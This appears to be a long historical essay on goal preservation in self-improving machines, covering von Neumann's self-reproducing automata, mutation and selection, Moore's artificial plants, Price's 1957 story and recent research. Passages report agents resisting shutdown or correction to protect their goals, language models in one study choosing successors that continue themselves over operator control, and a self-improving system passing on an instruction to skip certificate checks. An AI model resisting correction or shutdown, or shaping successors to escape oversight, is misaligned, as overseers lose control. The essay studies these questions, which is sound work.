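# Why Good, von Neumann and other early writers on self-improving machines did not ask whether goals would be preserved

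## The question: does a machine's goal survive when it builds a better machine?

A machine that designs machines may design one better than itself, and the new machine may do the same. Goal preservation means that each successor pursues the same goal as the machine that made it. Between 1948 and 1953, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how an automaton could build a copy of itself from a stored description. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design still cleverer ones, in a runaway process he called the intelligence explosion. Neither discussed at any length whether the machines' goals would be preserved. Researchers began to study that question seriously only after 2000, and it has since become a practical one. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) observes that language models now help build their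 own successors by generating training data, evaluating intermediate versions and steering training runs.

### Goals, self-modification and successors

A machine's goal, in the sense used here, is whatever its behaviour is organised to bring about. (Good's word for it was "aim".) A chess program has the goal of winning if it picks its moves because they lead to wins, whether or not its code mentions winning. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used much the same idea in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008. He described an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it uses neural networks or theorem provers. Theorists often write the goal as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and model the machine as picking the action with the highest expected utility.

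The definition is hard to apply. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a common behavioural test, by which a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. By this test, a mouse that keeps moving towards cheese has the goal of reaching it. But the same behaviour usually fits several similar goals. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win by a margin may play identically for a long time. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If we cannot tell which of two similar goals the old machine had, we cannot tell whether the new one kept it. This is less of a problem when the designers wrote the goal down as a formula. But according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, neural networks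 and evolutionary algorithms have no "slot" for a goal, and the goal such a system ends up with may be very hard to predict.

A written goal also does not settle what a machine will do. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and ran 54 experiments. Declarations of honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models and lasted through repeated rewriting, in one run through more than 100 versions. Stroganov measured the text of the prompts rather than the models' behavior, so the experiments show that the text survived, which is a weaker result than showing that a goal survived.

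*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes changes to a machine's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, from changes to its utility function, the standard by which it scores results. A chess program that learns to search faster has changed its policy but kept its goal. If it starts to value draws, its goal has changed, and its policy will change too because different moves now lead to higher-scoring results. The paper's definition of self-modification is deliberately broad, covering both a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

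A "successor" here is either a separate machine that an earlier machine designed or built, or the later version of a machine that changed itself. The goal's survival depends little on whether the new code runs on a new computer or replaces the old code. Current writers often use "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, require that a system revise how it does its task, how it learns, and the mechanism that makes these revisions, and that it then reuse the revised mechanism. A chess program that tunes its openings does not meet this definition, but one that rewrites its own procedure for designing its next version does.

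### Five questions and one chess program

"Does the goal survive?" combines at least five questions, and writers easily slip from one to another. In his lecture, Omohundro moved within ten minutes from a robot that resists being switched off to a self-modification that subtly changes the goal, then to the deliberate protection of goals, and finally to a badly formulated goal. These problems have different causes and need different remedies, so they should have separate names.

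| Name | Question |
|---|---|
| Initial-goal question | What goal should people give the first machine? |
| Control question | Can people restrain or correct the machine? |
| Copying question | Does the goal come through unchanged by errors and selection when machines make machines? |
| Choosing question | Would a machine want its successor to share its goal? |
| Checking question | Can a machine establish that a more capable successor will keep the goal? |

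"Want" is shorthand. A machine wants an outcome, in this sense, if its decision procedure ranks that outcome above the alternatives.

Suppose that the owner of a chess program asks it to design a better chess program. The owner hopes for a program that wins games, under the rules, against strong opponents. (An ordinary chess engine could not take the order, since it searches over board positions and drawing up a design is not one of its moves. The program in the example has broad abilities and a goal that concerns only chess.)

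Suppose the owner of a chess program originally wrote its goal as "make the number in the win counter as large as possible". Omohundro used this case to show how much the wording matters, because a program can raise the counter without playing chess at all. If the old program copies this goal exactly into its successor and proves that it has done so, the owner gets a machine that counts upwards, and every later safeguard has protected the mistake in the initial goal. Everitt and colleagues, who proved a theorem about when agents keep their goals, acknowledge that such safety is little consolation if the original utility function is bad.

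Suppose now that the owner words the goal properly. The new program keeps the goal and plays superb chess, but it stops the owner from turning it off because it cannot win games while it is off. Here, preserving the goal may even make control harder. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as one drawback of the agents that best preserve their goals. If the designers find a mistake in the goal and try to fix it, the agent will resist. The reverse is just as possible. The new program may have drifted into playing checkers while the owner can still turn it off. The original goal is then lost, but the owner can repair the damage if they notice it.

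This kind of drift can happen even if no machine prefers checkers. If the old program miscopies one sign in the scoring rule, the new program will play to lose. Selection can also change the goal. Suppose the old program produces a thousand variants with small random differences and keeps the ones that win the most test games. A variant that wins by crashing its opponents' software will survive, and after enough rounds all the remaining programs may be built around crashing software. This can happen without the old program ever ranking that goal above chess, because its test counts a win by crashing the same as a win by playing well.

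Pu and colleagues describe a related case, an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that modifies both a coding agent and its own improvement procedure. The researchers planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. In response, the system gave the coding agent a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean material. They inherited a bad instruction rather than a goal, but the case shows that a successor can keep too much of its predecessor, including its faults, as well as too little. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" to detect changes across cycles of self-improvement, based on differences in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. Such an index can show that a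 successor differs from its parent, but someone must still judge whether the difference affects the goal or only the manner of pursuing it.

Suppose, then, that a program can give its successor exactly the goal it selects. Its choice will depend on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the text interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the top score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the result. To use invented figures, suppose the program now expects to win 60 games in 100. It would win 80 if it kept its goal and improved its play, but only 5 if it replaced its goal, because every move would then get the same score.

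- A program that scores each future by the goal it will have by then gives the replacement a perfect 100, and takes it. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic.
- An ignorant agent, in their terms, overlooks the effect of the change on its later moves. It predicts 60 wins either way and is indifferent, so it may wreck itself by accident.
- A realistic agent predicts how its successor will actually play and scores the result by the goal it has today. It compares 80 with 5 and leaves its goal alone.

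The equations for the hedonistic and realistic agents differ partly in a subscript. The realistic agent adds up future values of u<sub>t</sub>, the scoring rule in force now, while the hedonistic agent uses u<sub>k+1</sub>, the rule in force after each later step. So the claim that a rational machine will try to keep its goal is true of some designs and false of others. The hedonistic program can fail even if its first goal was sound, its copying is exact and its owner can still unplug it. It may also predict correctly what its successor will be like, and it chooses that successor because of those traits.

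Hao and Ho put a version of the choosing question to five openly available language models. Each model read that it had developed a far more capable successor and would now be retired. It could train the successor as its own continuation, make it take orders from the retired model first, or have it follow the human operator. The original models chose the operator in 96% of answers. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that state what the word "I" refers to and express no preference. The versions that learned to identify with their objective chose the operator in only 46% of answers and made the successor a continuation in 44%. The models were answering hypothetical multiple-choice questions and had no power to build anything, but the results suggest that training that never mentions successors can greatly change a model's disposition towards its own.

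Even if the old program has a sound goal, aims to pass it on to its successor and can copy any formula exactly, it may be unable to check that the successor has the same goal. A better chess program is not simply the old one run faster, so the old program may not understand its moves. If the new program gives up its queen on move 14, the sacrifice might win thirty moves later, further ahead than the old program can search, or the new program might have stopped playing to win. If the old program could always tell which by inspecting the moves, it would already play about as well as its successor, so it has to reason about the successor's design in general instead. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an entry on an online forum where much of this theory developed, states the problem as how the original agent can trust the agents it generates, and those they generate in turn, to keep goals similar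 to its own. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle for a machine that trusts only what it can formally prove.

A machine that wants to preserve its goal may still fail to do so. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) defines an agent with an incentive to keep its successors' reward functions equivalent to its own, notes that the incentive gives no absolute guarantee, and reports simulations in which the agent fails to preserve the function. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, argues that even a machine with many replicas will usually protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its utility function than of theirs. The ability to build a better machine might also come before the ability to check it, a situation the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "competence gap", according to a discussion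 on GreaterWrong. Even a valid proof about a design doesn't rule out faults introduced when some other process turns the design into a working program.

### Why the history matters

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation founded in 2000, did much to turn these puzzles into a research subject. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and MIRI (2013) remarked that the new name also suited its shift towards more technical research. Its FAQ from that period says that a friendly AI would need a design that "stably retains that goal as it edits its own code", and calls this perhaps the primary difficulty of the project. The FAQ lists the institute itself, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a few others as working on friendly AI. Some think that without these few people the question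 might have waited a long time; others think that anyone who reflected seriously on self-improving machines would have come upon it. Von Neumann and Good reflected on such machines decades before the institute existed, so what they asked and failed to ask is evidence in that dispute.

Von Neumann and Good were also unusually well placed to ask this question. Von Neumann helped to found the modern theory of utility, which later writers used to state the problem. Good wrote that the first machine must have the right aim, which is an answer to the initial-goal question. An engineer who built on von Neumann's design warned against letting self-reproducing machines evolve, which comes close to the copying question. But although von Neumann and Good each described a machine that makes a better machine, neither examined whether the second machine would pursue the first one's goal.

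## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automata, 1948–1953

Von Neumann came to study machines that build machines through a puzzle about complexity. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and this seems to be true in general, because whatever makes a thing must contain a complete description of it and the means to carry out that description. So each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before. Yet animals and plants reproduce without getting simpler, and over long stretches of evolution their descendants have become much more complicated.

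Von Neumann worked on the puzzle in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and in a manuscript that he began in the autumn of 1952 and put aside about a year later. The Pasadena lecture is *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The rest came out after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which the logician Arthur Burks edited and completed. The recording of the Illinois lectures no longer exists, the transcript had gaps and unintelligible passages, and Burks often had to use his own words, so no single phrase in that text is strong evidence of von Neumann's wording. But the construction and the remarks on mutation appear in all three versions, and von Neumann wrote the other two himself.

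### Complication and the critical size

Von Neumann wanted to explain the growth of something he called "complication", for want of a better name. In the Illinois lectures he said that an object's complication was "how involved its purposive operations are", not how involved the object itself is. A heap of gravel has an intricate arrangement of stones but can do almost nothing, so its complication is low. He had no way to measure complication, so he used the number of parts as a very crude substitute.

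The definition therefore takes account of a machine's purpose, but only of how difficult that purpose is to achieve. A machine that plays superb chess and one that plays superb checkers might have the same complication. If the chess machine built the checkers machine, the goal would change with no loss of complication. Von Neumann was asking whether a machine could build another without losing complication, and his measure would not have registered the change of goal.

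Von Neumann's answer was that below some minimum number of parts, every machine makes only machines simpler than itself. Above that minimum, he said at Illinois, the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and have greater potential. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, for parts of a reasonable kind. In his 1948 lecture he said more mildly that beyond the minimum level, complication can become "self-supporting and even increasing".

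Von Neumann's threshold resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but it concerns what a machine can build. A large enough machine can build something bigger and more complex than itself if someone gives it a description of that thing. Von Neumann said explicitly in the 1948 lecture that the description would then be bigger too. The extra complexity comes from the description, which Good's machine would write itself.

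### The constructor, the copier, the controller and the description

Von Neumann imagined his automaton floating in a container with an unlimited supply of loose parts. In June 1948 he listed eight kinds of part to a small group at Princeton: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a welding device, a cutting device, and a muscle that contracts. He warned that a bad choice of parts could ruin the problem, because parts that are too large already do what the theory is meant to explain, while parts that are too small leave the theorist working on chemistry instead. A chain of girders serves as the machine's tape, and each joint stores a 1 if a side piece is attached and a 0 if not.

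Any automaton made of these parts has a description that fits on such a chain. He wrote φ(X) for the description of X. The idea came from the logician Alan Turing, who had shown that a single computing machine can imitate every other if it has a description of the other to work from. Von Neumann needed a machine that would build the thing described, and he put it together from three units:

- **A**, the constructor, takes φ(X), collects parts and builds X, using up the description as it goes.
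- **B**, the copier, takes any description and turns it into two identical ones.
- **C**, the controller, switches A and B on at the right moments, ties the new machine to a copy of the description, and cuts the pair loose.

None of the three can reproduce itself. But X can be anything, so let X be A + B + C. The machine then works as follows.

1. At the start there is one machine, A + B + C, with the description φ(A + B + C) attached.
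2. C switches on B, and there are now two copies of the description.
3. C switches on A, which builds a second A + B + C and uses up one copy.
4. C ties the remaining copy to the new machine and releases it.

The new machine is complete and can reproduce in turn. The old one has passed on its only description and can no longer reproduce, though Burks points out that both machines would end up complete if B made three copies instead of two. The argument is not circular, despite appearances, because von Neumann defined A, B and C for an arbitrary X before he chose a particular one.

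According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, the builder interprets the description on the tape and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The chapter identifies this double use as the step that avoids an infinite regress, since the description never has to contain a description of itself. In the later manuscript, von Neumann considered a machine that would inspect its own body and work out the description from that. He rejected the idea because he expected it to lead to logical paradoxes of self-reference, so everything a machine inherits comes through the description, φ.

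He then added another unit, D, which could be any automaton, and attached φ(A + B + C + D) to the machine. Every generation then builds the next one with a D in it. He described D as a by-product and compared it to the enzymes that a gene produces while also reproducing itself. (These letters follow the Illinois lectures. In the 1948 lecture and the later manuscript, he called the added automaton F and used D for other units.)

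Von Neumann never called D the machine's purpose. But A, B and C are the same in every line of machines, so an owner who wants a line that does something besides reproduce, such as compute tables or play chess, has to put the equipment and instructions for it into D. *From Idea to Reality* treats this as the whole point of the design, claiming that von Neumann saw reproduction and evolution as a means of getting automata that could solve real problems. The passage it cites doesn't mention practical problems. Burks's preface is better support, since it reports that von Neumann thought a theory of complicated automata was essential for building very large computers.

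A, B and C will build whatever φ describes. This design immediately raises the copying question but not the choosing question, because no part of the machine compares one possible successor with another.

### Which errors die out and which are passed on

Von Neumann used "mutation" to mean a random change to one element anywhere in the machine or its description. The effect depends on where the change occurs.

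| Where the change falls | What happens next |
|---|---|
| In A, B or C itself | The machine usually cannot reproduce completely. He called this lethal. |
| In the description of A, B or C | The machine builds a faulty successor, and the successor is sterile. |
| In the description of D | The successor has D′ in place of D, reproduces normally, and passes D′ on. |

He did not list a fourth case, in which the physical D changes but the description does not. The machine's design implies that this machine will behave differently but its successors will have the original D, because only changes to the description are passed on.

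Von Neumann was pleased with the third case. He had been looking for a definition of self-reproduction that would exclude growing crystals, which make more of themselves but which nobody regards as reproducing in the interesting sense. He therefore required that a self-reproducing thing be capable of inheritable mutations as well as of making another like itself. By that definition, a machine whose D could never change would not count as self-reproducing. He wanted evolution, which needs inherited change, and D is the part where such change can happen without ending the line of descent.

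Reproduction removes errors from the parts that do the reproducing, because a machine with a bad constructor has no descendants. It does not remove errors from D, so if the machine's purpose is in D, errors in that purpose can be passed on.

As an invented example, suppose the description of D takes 10,000 symbols and the copier gets one symbol in a million wrong. The expected number of errors is 0.01 per copy, so D changes in about 1% of generations. The chance that D survives 100 generations unchanged is (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 37%. By about generation 69, it has changed in half of all lines of descent.

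Suppose the description of A, B and C takes another 190,000 symbols, and any error in it leaves the machine unable to reproduce. About 17% of copies will have such an error, but if each machine makes several successors, the line will continue through the other 83%. After 100 generations, every machine still able to reproduce will have A, B and C intact, but 63% of them will have a changed D.

Most of these changes would do damage. A single wrong symbol is much more likely to stop a chess-playing machine from working than to turn it into a good checkers player. But a broken D does not hurt the line, and may even help it, because the machine may have more time and material for reproduction. If machines without a working D left just 5% more successors in each generation, after 100 generations their line would have about 130 times as many descendants as a line that had kept it. Copying errors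 alone would change the machines' purposes in different directions, but selection can push all the lines in the same direction, away from what the owner wanted. The engineer Edward Moore later warned against letting such machines evolve.

In the discussion after the 1948 lecture, which is printed with von Neumann's paper, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for having, from the start, a "blueprint of what the machine is supposed to do". A psychiatrist, he said, has no blueprint and knows only that the machine is giving wrong answers. The designer of a line of self-reproducing automata has a blueprint for the first one, but an engineer who found a machine from the hundredth generation, with no record of its ancestors, would be in the psychiatrist's position.

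### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann knew a good deal about keeping errors from spoiling a machine's results. In January 1952 he lectured at the California Institute of Technology on building reliable organisms from unreliable components, and he was already thinking about the problem in 1948. In the Pasadena discussion that year, the biologist Paul Weiss doubted that any machine could be ready for all the disturbances that a nervous system survives. Von Neumann replied with a calculation. A machine that makes one error in 10<sup>10</sup> operations will make about 100 errors in a problem that needs 10<sup>12</sup>, and its answer will be worthless. If three such machines run side by side and adopt the majority result after every operation, the answer is wrong only if two machines err at the same step. The chance of that happening anywhere in the problem is about one in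 33 million.

The same arrangement would protect D. If each machine carried three copies of its description and followed the majority at every symbol, the error rate per symbol would fall from one in a million to about three in a trillion. This ignores faults in the comparison, as von Neumann's example did. With D at 10,000 symbols, the share of lines of descent in which it had changed after 100 generations would drop from 63% to about three in a million. Von Neumann presented the method in September 1948, in the same lecture as the self-reproducing automaton, and applied it there to long calculations.

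Von Neumann also had a reason not to protect descriptions this way. He wanted lines of machines that change, and a protected line would hardly ever do so. Protecting the goal while letting the abilities vary would require something like the distinction that Everitt and colleagues drew in 2016 between a machine's utility function and its policy. Von Neumann's description D contains both the goal and the abilities. In his scheme, a mutation that improves the machine's chess and one that makes it play for a draw are the same kind of event, because each replaces D with D′.

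Von Neumann also considered making machines more reliable by having a second machine watch the first and correct it. He objected that nothing would then check the second machine's errors, quoting the Latin line about who will guard the guards. Adding a third and a fourth machine only moves the problem. This resembles later worries about checking, but he was thinking of malfunctions, where everybody agrees on what the right output would have been.

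The other remark is in the fourth Illinois lecture, where von Neumann suggested that living things survive errors because their parts have some independence and can reorganise themselves or take control in an emergency. But this independence also means that the parts may become antagonistic and stop being "friendly and cooperative". He said this could be observed in the human nervous system but not yet in artificial machines. So he saw that a system made of capable, independent parts might lose its common purpose. He was discussing the parts of a single organism, though, and did not raise the point again in the next lecture, when he came to machines that produce other machines.

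### Evolution from less efficient to more efficient

The manuscript of 1952–53 opens with five questions, lettered (A) to (E). The first four are whether automata can carry out all logical operations, build other automata, build any automaton, and build themselves. Von Neumann regarded (A) as already answered and promised to answer yes to (B), (C) and (D). Question (E), on evolution, is whether the construction of automata by automata can go from simpler types to more complicated ones and, "assuming some suitable definition of 'efficiency'", from less efficient automata to more efficient ones.

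He did not define "efficiency", and said that any answer to (E) would have limited value until someone stated the question, and particularly the meaning of that word, less ambiguously. Doing so would probably have required saying what the machines were for. If efficiency means leaving many descendants, a line becomes more efficient by losing a D that uses up resources. If it means doing D's job well, something has to test each new D against the job, and A, B and C do no testing. Von Neumann had made a related point at Illinois, where he said that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without specifying its surroundings, or to call a computer fast without specifying the problems it will get. That point could easily have led him to consider a fixed job that every generation must do equally well, but he was interested in what could change.

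Von Neumann gave question (E) only a few paragraphs. He suggested giving the automaton devices that would alter the description it passes on, depending on the stimuli it had received during its life. Such a machine would use its experience to revise the plan for its successor, including D. He called this "a step in the right direction" and added that it needed much more analysis. It is the closest these texts come to a machine that designs its successor, and it raises the choosing question directly, because the device must have some rule for deciding which experiences lead to which alterations. After a run of losses at chess, one rule could improve the successor's chess, while another could replace chess with a game that is easier to win. He promised further remarks on the subject and planned a chapter of general considerations to follow the detailed constructions, but died before writing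 it.

He also noted that his automata could come into conflict with one another, and that such conflicts might drive natural selection as they do in nature. He wrote that the conditions for this "deserve study". He had already spent several pages on a simpler kind of conflict. If a machine builds its second successor on the same site as the first, it will wreck both, because the first is by then active and will interfere. So he did consider how successors might affect their parent's work, and he solved the problem geometrically, by having each machine change the coordinates of the building site after every construction, using a rule that keeps all its descendants out of each other's way.

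The manuscript stops before the tape unit is finished, and Burks completed the design. The design uses an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had suggested a grid of cells as easier to reason about than floating girders. According to *From Idea to Reality*, one machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 cells, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

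Evolution in a computer started much sooner, on the machine at von Neumann's own institute. In 1953 Nils Barricelli, a visiting researcher, ran experiments on it at night with numbers that copied themselves along a strip of squares. In his early rules, a number *n* copied itself into the square *n* places away, and collisions between numbers produced mutations. When he changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another, groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, competed, and acquired parasites. *From Idea to Reality* reports his conclusion that evolution improved their ability to survive, which is one definition of efficiency.

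Barricelli then wanted to know whether evolution could produce groups that were good at a task he had set. In runs on another computer in 1959 and 1960, when two groups tried to copy themselves into the same place, they had to play a simple board game for it. In several runs, the share of groups with some skill at the game rose. The results varied, however. Although Barricelli had tied survival to the game as directly as he could, in at least one run a parasite evolved that survived by other means and stopped its host from improving further.

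### What no automaton can predict

In his second Illinois lecture, von Neumann said that it is possible to build an automaton that can do anything any automaton can do, but not one that "will predict the behavior of any arbitrary automaton". This follows from a theorem of Turing's. If a predictor could determine from any machine's description whether that machine will ever stop, one could build a machine that runs the predictor on its own description and then does the opposite. It would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist.

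Von Neumann said that, in general, it is easier to predict what a simple object will do than to build it, and that the reverse is true of complicated objects. He mentioned a theorem of Kurt Gödel's in support, but Burks could not find it and wrote to Gödel to ask. Gödel guessed that von Neumann had meant the result that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. This result shows that describing what a mechanism does can require more abstract terms than describing how it is made, but Gödel added that it implies nothing about which description is longer. Von Neumann's general claim therefore went somewhat beyond what anyone had proved.

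Three lectures later, when von Neumann introduced the critical size above which machines can build more complex machines, he remarked that the conclusion was in harmony with these results in logic. He therefore claimed in the same course of lectures both that complicated machines can produce successors more complicated than themselves and that they are easier to produce than to predict. Together these claims suggest that a machine could build a successor without being able to tell what the successor would do, but von Neumann never combined them in that way.

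The inference would not have been strictly valid. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every machine, but a particular machine may still be able to predict a particular successor, or may keep to designs simple enough to analyse. Later researchers took a more specific obstacle from Löb's theorem, one that applies to a machine reasoning about successors that reason as it does. Checking a successor also requires a goal to check for, and von Neumann had not given his automata one.

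### Utility, and the worries of 1955

He had the means to do so. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which he published with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, sets out the conditions under which a utility function can represent a person's choices between gambles. Suppose a chess player's utility is 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. If the player is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, then the utility of a draw is 0.4.

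A table of such numbers could be included in D. A copying error might then change the value of a draw from 0.4 to 0.9, and the successor would play as skilfully as before but aim for draws. Whether goals are preserved thus becomes the precise question of whether the successor's numbers match the parent's. But game theory takes the players' preferences as given, and automata theory doesn't include preferences at all. Von Neumann founded game theory and a good part of automata theory, but as far as these texts show, he did not use the first in the second.

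Von Neumann was not complacent about technology either. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune*, he argued that the world was heading for a crisis because new techniques now had effects on the scale of the whole planet, which left no room to absorb them. Nuclear weapons were the most obvious case, and he expected control of the climate to follow within decades. A 2018 Fabius Maximus blog post, *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century*, reprints most of the essay, including a section on automation. In that section, von Neumann described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that ran for long periods with only a few errors a day or a week, and predicted that such machines would take over much industrial control and planning. He called overall progress in the field "explosive", the word he had used at Illinois for machines that build machines.

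In 1955 von Neumann thought the danger was intrinsic to technology, because useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate. But he also held that technology is neutral and provides "only means of control applicable to any purpose". On this view, the purposes belong to people. His own automaton doesn't fit that description very well. The part he called D may at first serve its owner's purpose, but copying errors mean that after enough generations the machines will be doing something no person chose.

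Von Neumann did not believe in a general remedy. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and he dismissed the search for automatically safe channels. In the essay's closing lines, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he wrote that it would be unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and that people would need "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

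Von Neumann's best-known thought about runaway progress survives only second-hand. In the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", a point after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. In Ulam's account, they discussed technology and changes in the way people live, but not machines that build other machines. People often take the conversation for an early forecast of self-improving machines because of the word "singularity". Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word.

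## Engineers and storytellers who asked what the descendants would do, 1953–1983

Until the mid-1950s, few people knew about von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton unless they had heard him lecture. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny described it in *Scientific American*. Over the following decades engineers proposed uses for such machines. Some engineers and a few novelists also considered what the machines' descendants might do instead.

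### Moore's artificial living plants

A year later, the same magazine published the first practical proposal, *Artificial Living Plants* (1956) by the mathematician Edward Moore. It described a machine that would use sunlight, air, sea water and sand instead of ready-made parts. The machine would stand on a beach, extract magnesium from the water and silicon from the sand, turn such materials into wires, gears and pipes, and assemble a copy of itself. Its owners would harvest the machines for their magnesium, as people harvest cotton or mahogany. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the proposal at length.

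Moore preferred this to an ordinary automatic factory because a factory turns out goods at a constant rate, while the plants would multiply. If their number doubled every year, one plant would become more than a billion in 30 years. *From Idea to Reality* reports that he considered the investment sensible only if the plants doubled faster than money does at compound interest. He thought five to ten years and $50–70 million might be enough if everything went well.

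He also saw that the plants would soon fill the oceans and continents if nobody stopped them, so he suggested building in a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where the owners could easily harvest them. He advised against giving the machine any ability to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

That clause is about the copying question, and his own design shows why it matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion plants each build one copy a year, and half of the two billion then swim to the harvesting station, leaving a billion. In one new plant in a million, a copying error removes the tendency to migrate, and that plant's descendants inherit the error. About a thousand strays appear in the first year. Nobody harvests them, so they double every year while new ones join them, and after about 20 years there are a billion. In von Neumann's scheme, a machine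 that lost its purpose might save some time and material. The advantage is greater for Moore's plants, because those that keep their purpose are melted down, and it grows the more thoroughly the owner harvests.

Moore's readers took up the economics first and the advice against evolution only later. The physicist Freeman Dyson commented in 1972 that people might restrict such machines on Earth for aesthetic or ecological reasons and have corals and oysters collect the minerals instead. In 1979 he imagined similar machines transforming deserts and other planets, and wondered whether they would overturn economists' conventional wisdom.

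### Price's inventor and the goals he could not build in

In October 1957 the magazine Computers and Automation printed "The Maker of Computing Machines", a story by George Price, who later became known for his work on evolution. In it, an old man of immense skill builds one series of computers after another. The Series 2 machines contain an Evaluator, a unit that receives measures of how well the machine is reaching its goals. The Evaluator favours the connections in use when the machine is doing well, and makes whichever relays are closed when it is doing badly harder to close in future.

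One of the Series 2 machine's built-in goals is to maintain its form. So when someone bolts the machine to the ground and rearranges its insides, its wheels spin back and forth, hoarse sounds come from its loudspeaker, and its Evaluator tries one connection after another to stop the work. Price was explaining behaviour that looks like pain, but he also described a machine that resists correction because correction conflicts with its goal. Omohundro and Everitt's group later analysed that resistance formally. This report treats it as part of the control question.

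Series 3 adds a Super-Evaluator, which lets a machine pursue distant goals by roundabout routes. The old man wants these machines to be benevolent. He can make a machine seek light by wiring a phototube to the Evaluator, but he can think of no device that would measure benevolence. So he gives them a few simple goals that he hopes experience will turn into benevolence, and he makes the Super-Evaluator powerful enough for the derived goals to become stronger than the original ones. The machines learn to destroy one another, and then to take one another apart slowly. He floods the field and starts again with the eight best, issues detailed rules, and lets his son go among them in disguise to teach them to love one another, but none of these attempts works.

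The derived goals are more independent in the original than in *From Idea to Reality*, which summarises them as creative ways of achieving the built-in goals. If they only served the built-in goals, the old man's mistake would simply be a bad initial goal. But he deliberately lets learned goals override built-in ones, so even a good initial goal could be overridden by something the machine learned later. Price therefore raised the initial-goal question very clearly, along with a kind of drift within a single learning machine.

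He did not extend this to machines that design better machines. When two Series 3 machines break into the laboratory and read the old man's notebooks, he fears they will learn "all my art" and threaten the world, so he shuts them out behind a wall. The only computers the Series 3 machines later build are crude Series 1 types, much simpler than themselves, which they use mainly for destruction. The story is also a retelling of the Bible, with a garden, an expulsion, a flood and a son. The Series 3 machines are human beings, and in the last lines the old man is waiting for them to blow themselves up. The story is good evidence that someone in 1957 could describe how a built-in goal gets displaced, but weaker evidence that he expected it to happen to computers.

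*From Idea to Reality* connects the story with Price's later work on altruism among relatives. An equation he published in 1970 has an even closer connection to the copying question, although he wrote it for living things. Let *z* be some trait and *w* the number of descendants an individual leaves. Then the change in the average of *z* from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

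where a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, meaning the tendency of individuals with more of the trait to leave more or fewer descendants. The second is the difference between parents and their offspring, including copying errors. Take Moore's plants again, and let *z* be 1 for a plant that comes to the harvest and 0 for a stray. Suppose that 90% come, that each of these leaves one descendant on average and each stray leaves two, and that 1% of the harvested plants' descendants lose the tendency. In one generation the share that comes falls from 90% to 81%. Selection accounts for about 8.2 of the nine points and copying errors for about 0.8. More accurate copying would remove only the 0.8 in that generation, so an owner who wants to prevent the loss has to do so before there are many strays.

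### Kolmogorov's three questions

On 6 April 1961 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave a lecture in Moscow called "Automata and Life". *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968) includes a popular account of it by his colleague N. G. Rychkova. The questions in it are whether machines can reproduce and then evolve into machines much better than the first ones, whether they can have emotions, and whether they can set themselves problems that their constructors did not give them.

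The account presents these as questions that people very often ask, so Kolmogorov was not claiming them as his own, and he warned that some of the wording was Rychkova's. Still, the first and last together come close to the question of goal preservation. If machines improve over the generations and can also choose their own problems, a natural next question is whether the improved ones will still be working on the original problem. Kolmogorov did not combine the questions in this way. He wanted to know what a machine could do in principle, and he saw no fundamental argument against answering yes to all three. He had no patience with people who avoided the subject by defining a machine as merely an artificial creation of man.

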